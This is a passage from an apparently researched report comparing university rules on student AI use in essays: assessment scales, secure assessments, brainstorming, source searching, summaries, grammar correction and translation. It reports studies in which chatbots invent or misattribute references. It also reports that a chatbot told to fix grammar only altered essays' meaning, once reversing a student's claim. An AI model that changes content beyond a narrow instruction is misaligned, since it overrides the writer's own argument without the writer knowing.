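Corbin and colleagues argue that categories general enough for a whole university will always be ambiguous in practice. Some students are confused, such as those at Brandeis who did not know they needed permission to use AI. An instructor can remove most of the doubt by writing "you may ask a chatbot to correct grammar, but not to rephrase sentences." Some will remain, because word processors now offer both functions side by side. Mark Bassett of Charles Sturt University goes further in *Blinded by the traffic lights* (2026), arguing that AI is now so embedded in everyday software that the idea of switching it on and off for a task is incoherent. A university can at least exempt trivial uses, as Yeshiva does.

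**Compliance.** Carrigan thinks most students start out wanting to learn and to follow the rules, and the Middlebury students who said a ban would make them much less likely to use AI lend this some support. But marks become unreliable if even some students break the rule and the marker can't tell which. Suppose 80 of 100 students obey a ban on AI drafting. Those 80 still get practice at drafting. But if AI writes better than the average student, the other 20 will be over-represented among the best essays, and the honest students will look worse by comparison. Bassett counts this harm to students who follow the guidance as a serious failing of scales.

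Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), considers it all but impossible to detect AI use with certainty. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), TEQSA tells universities to look for evidence of learning instead of investing mainly in detection. An instructor can still learn something by talking to students about their essays, but requiring that conversation is a structural change, which supports Corbin and colleagues' argument for such changes.

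The argument is convincing in its central claim that an instruction alone can't make the mark on an unsupervised essay good evidence of what the student can do unaided. Corbin and colleagues go further, saying that changing only the instructions is likely to do validity more harm than good. They support this by analysing existing frameworks, not by comparing courses with and without such rules. The harm depends on staff believing that the labels control AI use, or spending time on them that they would otherwise have spent redesigning assessments. Either could happen, but an instructor who knows that labels don't control AI use can avoid the first.

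Carrigan also points out that structural change is hard in large courses, because teachers need small classes and stable relationships with students to follow how each student's work develops. In courses with hundreds of students, universities resort to digital platforms, which weaken the security the universities wanted.

### What "any use permits all use" means

TEQSA says that allowing any use of generative AI "effectively permits its use for entire tasks in most instances", which affects every intermediate level of permission. For example, if students may brainstorm with a chatbot, an instructor who learns that a student used one still can't tell whether it also wrote the essay.

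"Effectively permits" means that the university can't prevent the use, not that it has authorised it. A Yeshiva student at UG 2 who submits a chatbot's essay has still committed misconduct. A complete ban on AI in take-home work is no easier to enforce, so TEQSA's claim is no reason to prefer a ban to partial permission. The claim also has exceptions. If students plan an essay at home with AI and then write it in a supervised room without it, the university can enforce a "planning only" limit.

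Dawson and Liu both had a central role in writing TEQSA's guidance, and Liu helped devise Sydney's two lanes, so the agreement between the three sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Furze's 2024 concession is stronger evidence because he comes from the other side of the debate. He wrote that permitting any use in effect permits all use, that traditional security is possible only at Level 1, and that the distinctions between the higher levels of the 2023 scale were "somewhat arbitrary".

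Furze would keep the levels because the scale was meant for designing assessments, and he considers using it for security a mistake. He expects many students who are asked to stop at Level 2 to comply and "a sizeable number" not to. In their commentary, Furze, Perkins and Roe therefore tell staff to check first whether the existing assessment is valid, then choose a level, and then rewrite the brief, the marking criteria and the evidence that students must supply. They also recommend gathering evidence of learning over time instead of relying on a single assignment.

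For example, Perkins and colleagues describe a film course at Level 2 in which students submit a storyboard worth 25% of the grade before making a documentary worth 75%. The instructor teaches them to use AI for research and sketches, and marks their understanding of shot sequence and pace. This is a better task than an essay labelled "planning only" because the planning itself is marked. The storyboard alone still doesn't show that the student made the choices in it, but a supervised element in which someone asks about them would make the mark trustworthy.

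Sydney's ban on restrictions is open to a different objection. Curtis (2025), in *The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions*, compares AI with ghostwriters. Universities can't always detect those either, but nobody proposes letting students hire them for assignments. Curtis concludes that there has to be a middle option that allows limited AI use. The comparison shows that a rule can be worth having even if people can break it undetected. But the mark is still weak evidence of ability if students can break the rule undetected, just as it is for an essay that a ghostwriter could have written.

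So the choice between a limit and Sydney's menu depends on what the unsupervised work is for. If it is practice, a clear limit probably helps students who want to learn but would otherwise gradually let AI do too much. Advice with a good reason might work as well, without penalising honest students or creating offences that staff can't prove. None of these sources tests limits against advice.

In *Beyond Scales*, Furze expects the two lanes to become outdated, as the scales did, because AI in glasses and other wearable devices is harder to keep out of exam rooms. He has already met schools that use the two lanes to justify more high-stakes exams.

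### Where to place the secure assessments

If only supervised work can certify an ability, a university has to decide how much supervised work to require and where. Australian universities have a legal reason to decide this, since national standards require students to demonstrate the specified learning outcomes. TEQSA describes three pathways.

A university can secure every unit (a single course or module) with at least one supervised task that students must pass. This is quick to introduce, leaves instructors in charge of their own assessments and gives employers visible assurance. But it depends on every instructor being able to run a secure task well, and it tends to lead to more exams. Securing each unit also doesn't guarantee that students have met the degree's learning outcomes if the units together don't cover them.

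Another option is to plan secure assessments across the whole degree. In a three-year degree of 24 units, the first approach needs at least 24 supervised tasks, whereas this one might need only one demanding task at the end of each year. TEQSA regards it as the most comprehensive response and expects it to reduce the workload eventually. Setting it up takes money and a lot of coordination, and instructors may resent losing control of their own units. This approach suits professional degrees with a fixed sequence of units, but it has few successful examples in degrees where students choose most of their units.

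The hybrid pathway groups some units, for instance by major or year, and secures the others one by one. It suits large, varied degrees and lets a university reform in stages. Its main risks are that an important outcome is missed between the groups and that the variation confuses students.

The whole-degree plan would be a poor fit for Brown, whose curriculum has few compulsory paths. An instructor acting alone can secure only their own course. Where a department can coordinate, the hybrid seems the most practical place to start, because it lets staff supervise the outcomes that matter most without examining everything.

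### Choosing a scheme for one assignment

One learning outcome at the University of Hertfordshire, for example, is being able to appraise strategies for planning a large research project. A department might assess this with a take-home essay comparing two research plans. It could choose a scheme as follows.

1. **Decide what students must be able to do without AI.** Here it is finding the weaknesses in a plan and weighing one plan against another. Writing flawless English isn't part of the outcome.
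2. **Check whether a secure assessment already covers it.** If every student later defends a research plan in an oral exam, the essay can be open practice. Suppose there is no such exam.
3. **Add a secure task that tests the same ability.** Students might spend an hour in a supervised room appraising a plan they haven't seen before. A quiz on research terminology would be easier to mark, but it would test something else.
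4. **Name the permitted uses in the essay.** The department is happy for AI to explain statistical terms and correct English, but wants students to do the comparison themselves. Yeshiva's UG 1 is too strict, because it leaves out explanations. UG 2 includes them but also allows AI to outline the essay, which could hand over the comparison. Level 2 of the revised AI Assessment Scale has the same problem and doesn't mention correction. The department should therefore write out the two permitted uses, and tell students to compare the plans themselves because they will have to do it again under supervision. At Sydney that last instruction could only be advice.
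5. **Work out what happens if AI writes the whole essay.** Say the essay counts for 60%, the supervised task for 40%, and the pass mark is 50. A chatbot's essay that earns 75 contributes 45 points, so the student needs only 5 more, or 12.5% on the supervised task. The department should make passing the supervised task compulsory.

That requirement stops a chatbot essay from securing a pass, but the essay can still raise the grade. A student who barely passes the supervised task with 50 and submits the same chatbot essay finishes with 65. If the grade also has to be reliable, the department can mark the essay pass or fail, as some disciplines at Sydney have considered doing for open work, and base the grade on the supervised task alone.

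## Topic exploration, source searching and planning

Before writing an essay, a student has to get a sense of the subject, think of possible topics, choose a question, find and read sources, and plan an argument. A chatbot can help with all of this without any of its text appearing in the essay, so a rule against submitting AI text doesn't settle whether such help is allowed. Take a history student who has to write 2,500 words on any aspect of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

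### Background on the subject

The student might begin by asking a chatbot what happened in 1918 and what historians disagree about. Unlike a textbook, it can answer at whatever level the student wants and take follow-up questions. But the student gets less practice at finding and judging overviews. This use rarely leaves a trace in the essay, except perhaps general claims with no source or one the student added afterwards.

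Yeshiva's default forbids even asking AI background questions, but search engines make such a rule hard to follow. Robert Morris University (2026) excludes "traditional search engines" from the restrictions in its AI policy, but it's unclear whether a results page with an AI answer at the top counts as traditional. Yeshiva exempts AI summaries that appear unasked, but typing a follow-up question beneath one would presumably count as AI use, and few students will notice that they have broken the rule. It seems better to allow background questions and require a proper source for every factual claim that needs one, since a marker can check that.

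### Topics and research questions

A chatbot can list twenty topics in seconds, including some the student might not have thought of. It can also narrow a topic, for example from "how governments responded" to "why two neighbouring cities closed their schools at different times".

Narrowing a question is probably the more valuable skill to practise. Students often learn it by starting with a question that is too broad, finding too much to read, and cutting it down. A student who accepts a chatbot's question skips that process and may not know whether there are sources to answer the question. An instructor might notice when the student can't explain why the essay compares those two cities and not others.

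Another possible sign of chatbot use is that several students submit nearly the same question. Students also choose the same topics because of the lectures, so the overlap isn't evidence against any one of them. But it raises the question of whether chatbots make a class's ideas more alike.

In a 2024 experiment summarised in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), people using ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more similar. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off in detail. It compares 200 ideas that MBA students produced in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, all for products costing up to $50 and aimed at college students. College-age raters liked the AI ideas better, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas came from GPT-4.

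The AI ideas were also much more alike. The researchers used software to score how similar the ideas were in meaning, from close to 0 for unrelated ideas to close to 1 for ideas with nearly the same meaning. The students' ideas averaged 0.22 and GPT-4's averaged 0.41 to 0.43. AI ideas were less varied in every dataset they reanalysed from three earlier studies.

Some later models came close to the students' variety, and a pool of ideas from four companies' models roughly matched it. But variety fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session with the same model (GPT-4o), a setup similar to thirty students each asking the same chatbot for a topic. Giving the sessions different invented personas, such as a nursing student who works nights, increased variety, so students may get more distinctive suggestions if they mention their own interests. However, the tests used models from 2023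 to early 2025 and asked for product ideas, not research questions.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a task closer to coursework. The analysis covered 247 paid crowdworkers, who each wrote two short essays with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had one AI assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and some had both, in different roles. The assistants commented on the writing and answered questions, but were instructed to offer suggestions, not solutions. On a similar scale, the ideas scored 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The effect of a single assistant was statistically detectable, but so small that an instructor would be unlikely to notice it.

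The kind of help AI gives may matter more than whether students use it. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people whose chatbot asked them questions came up with more varied ideas than people who worked with ideas the model supplied all at once. An instructor who wants a range of essays could therefore have students write down their own questions first, then answer questions from a chatbot.

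It is less clear how much a class loses when its ideas converge. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of averages and overall variety can't show whether the human ideas that AI leaves out are good. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less raters wanted to buy the product. But students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were both appealing and novel. Purchase ratings are also a poor guide to the value of research questions, since a student can learn a lot from an odd question that doesn't work out.

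This evidence justifies a rule that no two students may take the same question, or a short conversation in which each student defends their choice, but not a ban on brainstorming.

### Finding sources

Chatbots can suggest search terms, name articles and, in "deep research" modes, run many web searches before writing a report. A student who relies on them gets less practice at building a search, following footnotes and judging which sources to trust. Instructors are most familiar with the risk that a chatbot will invent references, but it can also misdescribe real ones or miss most of the sources on a topic.

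Early models very often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Newer models do better even without searching the web. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They could verify 78.3% of the references when the model ran at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. About another 9% were possible matches in each case, leaving 12% and 7% with no acceptable match, though some of those may exist outside the databases they searched.

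AI tools can still invent sources when they search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten tools from 2024 and 2025 gave as sources. Depending on the tool, 5–18% didn't open, and 3–13% had probably never existed, since a large web archive had no record of them. The two deep research tools did worse on average than ordinary chatbots with search, although one of them, OpenAI's, invented only 3.5%. In a separate test of three models, 5.4% of links failed for business questions and 11.4% for theology questions. When those models had a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1%, so this kind of error may become rare.

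A working link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on biomedical questions and found that nearly all the papers they cited existed. One AI judge estimated that 11% of these papers didn't support the claim they were cited for, and another estimated 16%. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support further into a paper. Still, a marker who checks only that references exist would miss all of these errors.

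Incomplete searches may be the biggest weakness of AI tools for a student writing a literature review. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools in July and August 2026 against a list of 102 articles that Schultz and others had already compiled. The articles all mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42. ChatGPT's deep research mode, which is closer to what most students would use, found 40, Gemini's named 16 and Claude's found 7. Together, the five tools found 57 articles, including 78% of those published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

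Limited access caused much of the shortfall. After a researcher logged in to the university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went from 15 to 79. The test was also hard, since many of the articles mention the phrase only in passing. Web of Science, a subscription database that doesn't search the full text, returned 11 results for it. A student who used only that database would have done worse than one who used ChatGPT. Students would do better to combine an AI search with the library's databases and check for missing older work.

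Non-existent references in a student's essay will probably be scattered among good ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that such references have become more common in research papers, where they usually make up a modest share of a paper's list. A plausible explanation is that authors accept some AI suggestions without checking them. Because these references appear in published papers, a student could also copy one without using a chatbot.

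Yeshiva holds students responsible if they submit an invented source without checking it. A stronger rule would require students to open every source they cite and give the page or passage they rely on. This rule would apply however students found the source, and markers could check whether they followed it.

### Summaries of readings

Suppose the student now has thirty articles and time to read eight. A chatbot can summarise all thirty, which helps the student choose which to read. But a student who cites articles from the summaries alone skips the reading that the essay was meant to require, and misses practice in working through a difficult text and judging how far to rely on it.

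Al Kalbani and colleagues' results suggest what such an essay would look like. They gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles. The tools correctly identified all 18 that discussed the weather pattern substantially, but they also put 40–79% of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing into that group. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which synthesis, found the tools' syntheses largely accurate but with little insight. So a marker might look for an essay that relies on an article for a point it barely mentions, or one that reports each source correctly but never weighs one against another, though weak students have always written essays like that.

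Policies on AI summaries vary. Yeshiva students need their instructor's permission to put course materials into outside AI systems, so a student whose instructor allows summaries could still break this separate rule by uploading the assigned chapter. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *AI policy based on a taxonomy of generative AI use for learning*, which reproduces the rules of one instructional technology course, discourages students from having AI summarise an article just to post the summary on a discussion board.

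For most research essays, it makes sense to let students use AI summaries to decide what to read, but not instead of reading the sources they cite. If the assignment is meant to teach students to read primary sources, the instructor has good reason to prohibit AI summaries of those sources altogether.

### Outlines

A student who asks a chatbot to put six pages of notes in a sensible order has already decided what the evidence shows, but one who asks for a plan before taking any notes gets the essay's argument from the chatbot and then looks for evidence to fit it. The second student loses practice in working out what a body of evidence supports, which is much of what a history essay is for. The essay may have a tidy structure with sources that don't quite fit it, and the student may struggle to explain the order of its sections.

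Many policies group outlining with brainstorming. One is CU Denver's *GenAI and the Academic Integrity Policy*, which uses the AI Assessment Scale. In Newgiza University's *For Instructors*, the template for most general undergraduate courses allows AI for both. The strictest template forbids AI for ideas, outlines and text because the course is meant to develop independent thinking. Some law schools also ban outlining with AI.

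### Whether preparation is part of the assignment

American Public University System's *Generative AI Policy* (2026) lists brainstorming for assignments as an appropriate use. Aspen University's *Faculty Handbook* includes a model syllabus statement that allows AI for brainstorming or study when the instructions don't mention it, but not for generating or materially rewriting submitted work.

There are decent reasons for this leniency. Students have always discussed topics with friends, librarians and tutors, and choosing one idea from a list still leaves nearly all the work to do. Instructors usually can't find out where an idea came from, so a ban would mainly restrict the students who choose to follow it.

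Yeshiva's opposing principle, that "preparatory work is work", is also right in an important way, because an essay can contain no AI-written sentences and still have a thesis, structure and sources that a chatbot chose. If the marking criteria include an original question or a well-organised argument, the student gets credit for the chatbot's choices. The comparison with friends doesn't justify all such help, because most instructors would object if a friend supplied the thesis and a plan for every paragraph.

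It is unclear how much students lose by planning with AI. Contractor and Reyes describe research on AI and learning as mixed. Microsoft (2025) reviewed such research and warns of overdependence on AI for basic remembering and understanding.

Three requests from the influenza student show how much the argument depends on what a student asks the chatbot to do. The table assesses them under Yeshiva's level for preparatory use, the Nebraska course policy, and the University of South Carolina's sample handbook language for graduate programmes.

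| Request | South Carolina | Nebraska course | Yeshiva, UG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background on the pandemic | Not listed, but close to the "study aids" it allows | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ten research questions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but the student can't submit an AI-worded question |
| A thesis with an outline | Outline allowed, core argument prohibited | Outline allowed, thesis not mentioned | Outline allowed, but AI can't write the submitted thesis |

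The lenient view is convincing when students use AI for background, because they learn something and still have to do the assignment. Asking AI for ten research questions is harder to judge. Who thought of the question matters a great deal in a dissertation, where finding a worthwhile question is part of the training, but hardly at all in a first-year course that teaches students to handle evidence.

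Yeshiva's view of the thesis and outline is stronger unless planning is unrelated to the learning outcome. South Carolina's sample language allows an outline but prohibits AI from generating core arguments, and these rules conflict because a detailed outline of an essay is largely its argument. At Yeshiva, a student who rewords the chatbot's thesis hasn't submitted AI text, but the idea is still the chatbot's. An instructor who cares about this should say explicitly that the student must decide on the main claim and the reasons for it.

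### Rules that depend on purpose

The Nebraska course policy is instead based on why students use AI. It draws on research by Olmanson, Hassani and Jeon. Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Generative AI Use for Course-Related Independent Learning*, identifies six patterns in qualitative data from two studies of undergraduate and graduate students. Some students avoid AI. Others use it to escape a task, get started, get feedback, learn, or "magnify" their work, which means doing more than the assignment requires.

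Olmanson turned these patterns into rules for the course. The policy prohibits having AI do all the work. It discourages using AI for busywork without permission, and students who see no point in a task should tell the instructor. Students may use AI to get started and to get feedback if they document the use and include it in the project. Magnifying is encouraged. Learning is "allowed" in one table of the policy and "encouraged" in another, and a drafter should make the two consistent.

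However, the same request can serve almost all of these purposes. Suppose the influenza student uploads an article on school closures and asks for a summary. The student may want to post the summary without reading the article, decide whether the article is worth reading, check the summary against one written earlier, get through a difficult statistical section, or add a source beyond the required eight. The prompt is the same in each case, and the chatbot may return the same text.

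One of the policy's own examples has this problem. Under "magnify", a theatre student who has to read three plays by one author and chart the playwright's development asks AI to help do the same for all of Shakespeare's plays. An ambitious student might read several more plays, but another might hand in a chart of the complete works without reading any of them.

Instructors can't see a student's purpose, and the student may not be sure of it either. A rule based on purpose would treat two students who did the same thing differently, depending on how well they described their motives. Documentation helps a little, because a transcript that begins with the student's own attempt looks different from one that begins with the assignment sheet, but the transcript can't show whether the student read the article afterwards.

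Advising students to consider their purpose in using AI still works well. *A Learning-Centered Undergraduate AI Policy*, which presents the same framework, aims to develop students' judgement about when AI supports learning and when it just gets a task finished. Honest students can ask themselves which it is doing, and instructors can use the same distinction to make the reasons for the rules easier to understand.

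The rules should name specific actions. For the influenza essay, an instructor could let students ask a chatbot for background, require each student to write three possible questions in class before asking AI for more, and accept only sources that the student has opened and cites by page. Students could use AI to reorder a plan, but only after writing down their main claim and the evidence for it. The instructor can supervise the writing of the questions and check the citations, but the rule about the plan depends on trust unless students also write the plan in class.

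## Drafting, rewriting, translation and correction

Once a student starts writing, AI can change the text that the instructor will mark, from correcting one letter to producing a whole essay that the student never reads. Most policies allow the smallest changes and forbid the largest, but they disagree about many of those in between.

### One paragraph at eight steps

Suppose the student writing about the 1918 influenza pandemic grew up speaking Spanish and drafts this in English:

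> In 1918 the two cities closed its schools in different weeks. Maybe this is because the newspapers in the first city has reported the deaths earlyer, so the parents was afraid before the officials decide anything.

The table shows what AI might do with it.

| Step | Possible result | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | "Earlyer" becomes "earlier" | One letter |
| Grammar suggestions | "…closed their schools… had reported… the parents were afraid before the officials decided anything" | A pronoun and some verbs |
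| Rephrasing a sentence | "Earlier newspaper reports of deaths in the first city probably alarmed parents before officials made a decision." | The wording, and "maybe" is now "probably" |
| Restructuring the paragraph | "Press coverage explains why the cities closed their schools at different times. Early reports of deaths alarmed parents and forced officials to act." | A guess becomes a fact, and the newspaper reports now force officials to act, which the student never claimed |
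| Translating the student's own draft | The student writes the paragraph in Spanish and a tool puts it into English | The ideas are the student's, but none of the English is |
| Drafting from notes | "Newspapers? Parents afraid?" becomes a finished argument | The student found the material, but AI decided what it shows |
| Drafting from the question alone | A paragraph about the powers of the two cities' health officers | The student's idea about newspapers disappears |
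| An AI agent completes the task | The agent finds the question on the course website, writes an answer and submits it | The student may not have read either |

Translation replaces every word but can leave the argument unchanged, whereas rephrasing one sentence made the student's claim more confident, so the steps can't be neatly ranked. A history instructor might reasonably object more to the rephrasing. The student might also miss the change in confidence, since people who need help with English are less likely to notice a shift from "maybe" to "probably".

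Chatbots can make changes like this even when the writer asks only for corrections. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to fixing grammar only. They then used software to estimate how much each revision changed the essay's meaning. The students' revisions shifted the meaning slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions were to fix grammar or make minimal edits.

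One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". Under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition under which the country would be ready.

The experts' comments covered content as well as language, so they may have led to bigger changes than a plain request for proofreading would. The models were also the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, and newer models may follow such instructions better. Still, an instructor who allows "grammar correction" by chatbot may receive work in which more than the grammar has changed. It is safer for students to ask for a list of errors and make the corrections themselves. The University of York's *Student guidance on using AI and translation tools* (2023) similarly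 lets writing software correct typing errors automatically but only point out poor grammar and phrasing.

### Where policies draw the line

Some policies depend on who wrote the first version. Yeshiva University limits AI at UG 1 to correcting text "you have already written". Columbia Law School's current policy, which took effect in August 2026, says that revising or paraphrasing AI-generated text doesn't by itself make it the student's work. A quarter of British undergraduates told HEPI that they generate text and then edit it, a practice Columbia's wording would cover.

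But a student can write three careless sentences and have a chatbot turn them into a good paragraph. The student passes the test by writing the first version, even though AI wrote the version that is graded. Yeshiva closes this gap at UG 1 by also barring AI from rewriting or restructuring the student's text. The test also gives an odd result for translation, since the student wrote the entire Spanish draft.

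Another test is whether an edit changes the meaning. The University of Melbourne's *Translation and editing tools* suggests applying the same limits to software as to human editors, who may not alter meaning. This test suits an essay in which the argument matters most, but it would allow a faithful translation of the whole essay, which Melbourne treats as misconduct. It also isn't enough to judge every edit. The University of Birmingham's *Using Grammarly responsibly within your academic work* lets students use the writing assistant Grammarly to cut unnecessary words, but not specifically to meet a word count, so whether a cut is allowed can depend on why the student made it.

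Policies can also limit edits by the size of the change. The default rule in Aspen University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* does this with the words "materially rewrite". York accepts translation of words and phrases but warns that translating whole sentences or more risks "false authorship". Limiting edits by size fits most people's idea of editing. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a human study in which the edits that raters found most human-like were small, such as capitalizing a letter or removing a redundant phrase.

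Replacing "maybe" with "probably" changes a claim, whereas correcting sixty verb endings alters most of an essay's sentences without changing its ideas. The University of North Texas' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), written for students of behaviour analysis, shows how hard it is to define the boundary between editing and proofreading. It forbids using AI for "editing", which includes changing word choice, but allows AI to substitute single words for clarity as part of "proofreading".

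York's guidance has a more serious problem, because a student who follows it carefully could produce the sort of essay that arouses suspicion. It allows students to improve their grammar with writing software, but warns that consistently flawless and cohesive work may suggest false authorship, particularly if the student can't write as well without the tools.

### Grammar assistants and AI in word processors

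Some rules also depend on which tool the student used. The University of Notre Dame's *Policy Update* (2024) classes suggestions from Grammarly and WordTune as AI-generated text, so an instructor's ban on generative AI covers both tools unless the instructor says otherwise. Penn State's *Language to Support Course/Assessment policies on Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools* offers instructors wording for a ban that names Grammarly and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

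Naming the tools removes some doubt, but one product can now correct a comma, rewrite a paragraph and draft an essay. Universities also provide these products. Chapman University's *Grammarly AI Agents Now Available to the Chapman Community* (2026) announces writing software for all students that helps with clarity and structure as well as grammar. A student could easily take the announcement as permission to use the software on an essay.

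Deciding which of a product's features to allow is more precise, but universities classify the features differently. Westcliff University's *Guidelines for Grammarly* (2025) accepts feedback on tone because it works like coaching and creates no new text. Birmingham forbids using software to change tone. North Texas allows Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar check without a declaration, but bars Word's text predictions and Google Docs' Smart Compose, which suggest words as the student types. Yeshiva exempts short suggestions of that kind. Lists of features also need updating whenever a company adds or renames a feature.

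Robert Morris University's *Academic Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) exempts "standard, non-generative spell-checkers" but counts AI features in word processors and grammar checkers as "integrated AI". Students usually can't tell which kind of software produced a red underline. If the syllabus doesn't mention AI, the university prohibits students from using it, so accepting a grammar suggestion in Word could technically break the rules.

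Yeshiva does not separate assistive tools from generative ones, on the grounds that assistive tools increasingly run on generative engines. Its policy is based instead on how much the tool does. This is the right principle, because the mark depends on what help the student had, not on how the software works.

Yeshiva's exemption for minimal uses, such as spellcheck and grammar underlining, distinguishes between tools because it applies only in the word processor where the student writes the document. A student needs no permission or disclosure if Google Docs catches "the parents was", but needs permission under UG 1 and must submit a written disclosure if a chatbot catches the same error.

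The exemption is still sensible because students can't easily avoid the checkers in their word processors, and instructors don't need a declaration about every underlined word. Having a word processor's built-in assistant rewrite a paragraph still counts as AI use. An instructor may restrict a minimal use only if it is central to what the assignment measures, such as spelling in a language course, and must state the restriction explicitly.

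Yeshiva's definitions cover features "built into, or integrated with" the word processor, but its summary for students mentions only built-in features. A Grammarly add-in for Word seems to qualify under the definitions but not under the summary, so the wording needs to be made consistent.

The University of Auckland's *Guidelines on permitted use of software in assessment activities* suggests a better basis for the whole range. Under it, software may be unacceptable if it does what students should be able to do independently. For the influenza essay, an instructor could write: "Any tool may correct spelling, punctuation and verb forms. No tool may rephrase a sentence, reorder a paragraph or add a claim." Students could follow this without knowing what technology their software uses, though they would still have to check that a chatbot had done only what they asked.

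Such a rule can also cover human help, as Birmingham's does. The University of Leeds' *Academic Integrity and Assistance Policy*, which replaced a traffic-light system for 2026–27, treats people and software differently. Students may normally use AI, including paid AI, unless the assessment brief restricts it. They may not pay a human proofreader, and friends may comment on the work but not edit it. So a flatmate may point out "the parents was" but not correct it, while a chatbot apparently may do both. It's hard to see why, since the marker learns the same amount about the student's English from the corrected essay in either case.

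### Writing in a second language

The case for allowing language help is that poor English can hide good thinking. If an essay is meant to show whether a student can explain a historical event, marking it down for wrong verb endings makes the mark less valid. University of the Arts London's *What do we mean by Machine Translation?* argues that translation tools reduce the mental load of working in a second language, and that universities should avoid penalising students who use them responsibly.

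Recent evidence suggests that non-native English speakers need help with writing. *Comparing Native and Non-native English Speakers' Behaviors in Collaborative Writing* (2025) found that non-native speakers spent much more time moving between writing and finding words across languages, which fragmented their work. AI help costs them less than a professional editor. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), AI-assisted writing grew more after ChatGPT's release in countries with lower English proficiency. *Patterns and Purposes* (2025) examined declarations of AI use in journal articles and found that 83% came from non-native speakers. Some of them used the translation tool DeepL, but no native speakers in the sample did.

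Most of this evidence concerns researchers, whose readers mainly want the findings. A university may also be certifying that a graduate can write in English. Columbia Law School calls effective communication in English a core competency for lawyers and sets some assignments partly to develop it. Newcastle University's *Using AI for Translation* and York both say that English is the language of assessment unless the university states otherwise.

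A trial by Abdulhai and colleagues suggests that expression and argument are also hard to separate. They asked 100 native English speakers to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. The 27 who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without a chatbot found theirs. The share of their essays that took no side was also 69% higher. Those who were given the chatbot but used it only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the group without one. But participants chose how heavily to use it, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. The trial also doesn't show how chatbots affect second-language writers, who may gain more from the help.

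The universities reach quite different conclusions. The table compares their rules for three kinds of help.

| University | Correcting grammar | Rephrasing for style | Translating one's own draft into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Law School | Allowed | Allowed, if the student judges each suggestion | Prohibited for submitted work |
| University of Melbourne | Allowed if acknowledged and it gains no marks | Misconduct if it gives an unfair advantage | Misconduct |
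| University of Birmingham | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited if the assignment assesses the student's English |
| University of North Texas | Allowed if declared | Prohibited | Not mentioned, so prohibited by default |
| University of Leeds | Allowed unless the brief restricts it | Allowed unless the brief restricts it | Translation aids allowed unless the brief restricts them |

Oral Roberts University's *Use of AI Translation Tools* lets students have AI translate a first draft into English, provided they check the result and follow their instructor's rules. Robert Morris University allows translation during lectures and discussions but not in assessments, unless the instructor permits it. UAL's *Student guide to the use of AI and translation tools* lets students draft ideas in their first language and translate them, but bans submitting machine-translated work. A student who corrects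 a translated draft before submitting it may still break that ban.

Columbia allows a student to write a clumsy paragraph in English and have AI improve its phrasing, tone and concision, but not to write an excellent paragraph in Korean and have AI translate it. This distinction is difficult to defend if the only concern is students' English. The first student has at least practised composing in English, but the two submitted paragraphs may be equally poor evidence of how well each student writes English.

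Melbourne accepts a grammar check as long as the student gains no marks from it, but almost any correction could gain marks if the marking criteria reward good English. An instructor who wants to allow correction should therefore take grammar out of the criteria. If English is a learning outcome, the department could assess it in a short supervised piece of writing and allow language help elsewhere.

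Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* describes a similar idea from Deakin University in Australia, called "reverse scaffolding". Students may use AI only for tasks they have already shown they can do alone. For example, they write a first essay without AI, then may use it for later essays if they document how. This works well for a native speaker who just wants to save time on proofreading. A second-language student who can't yet pass the first stage would wait longest for help, so a department should use this approach only where English is one of the learning outcomes.

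### Naming AI agents

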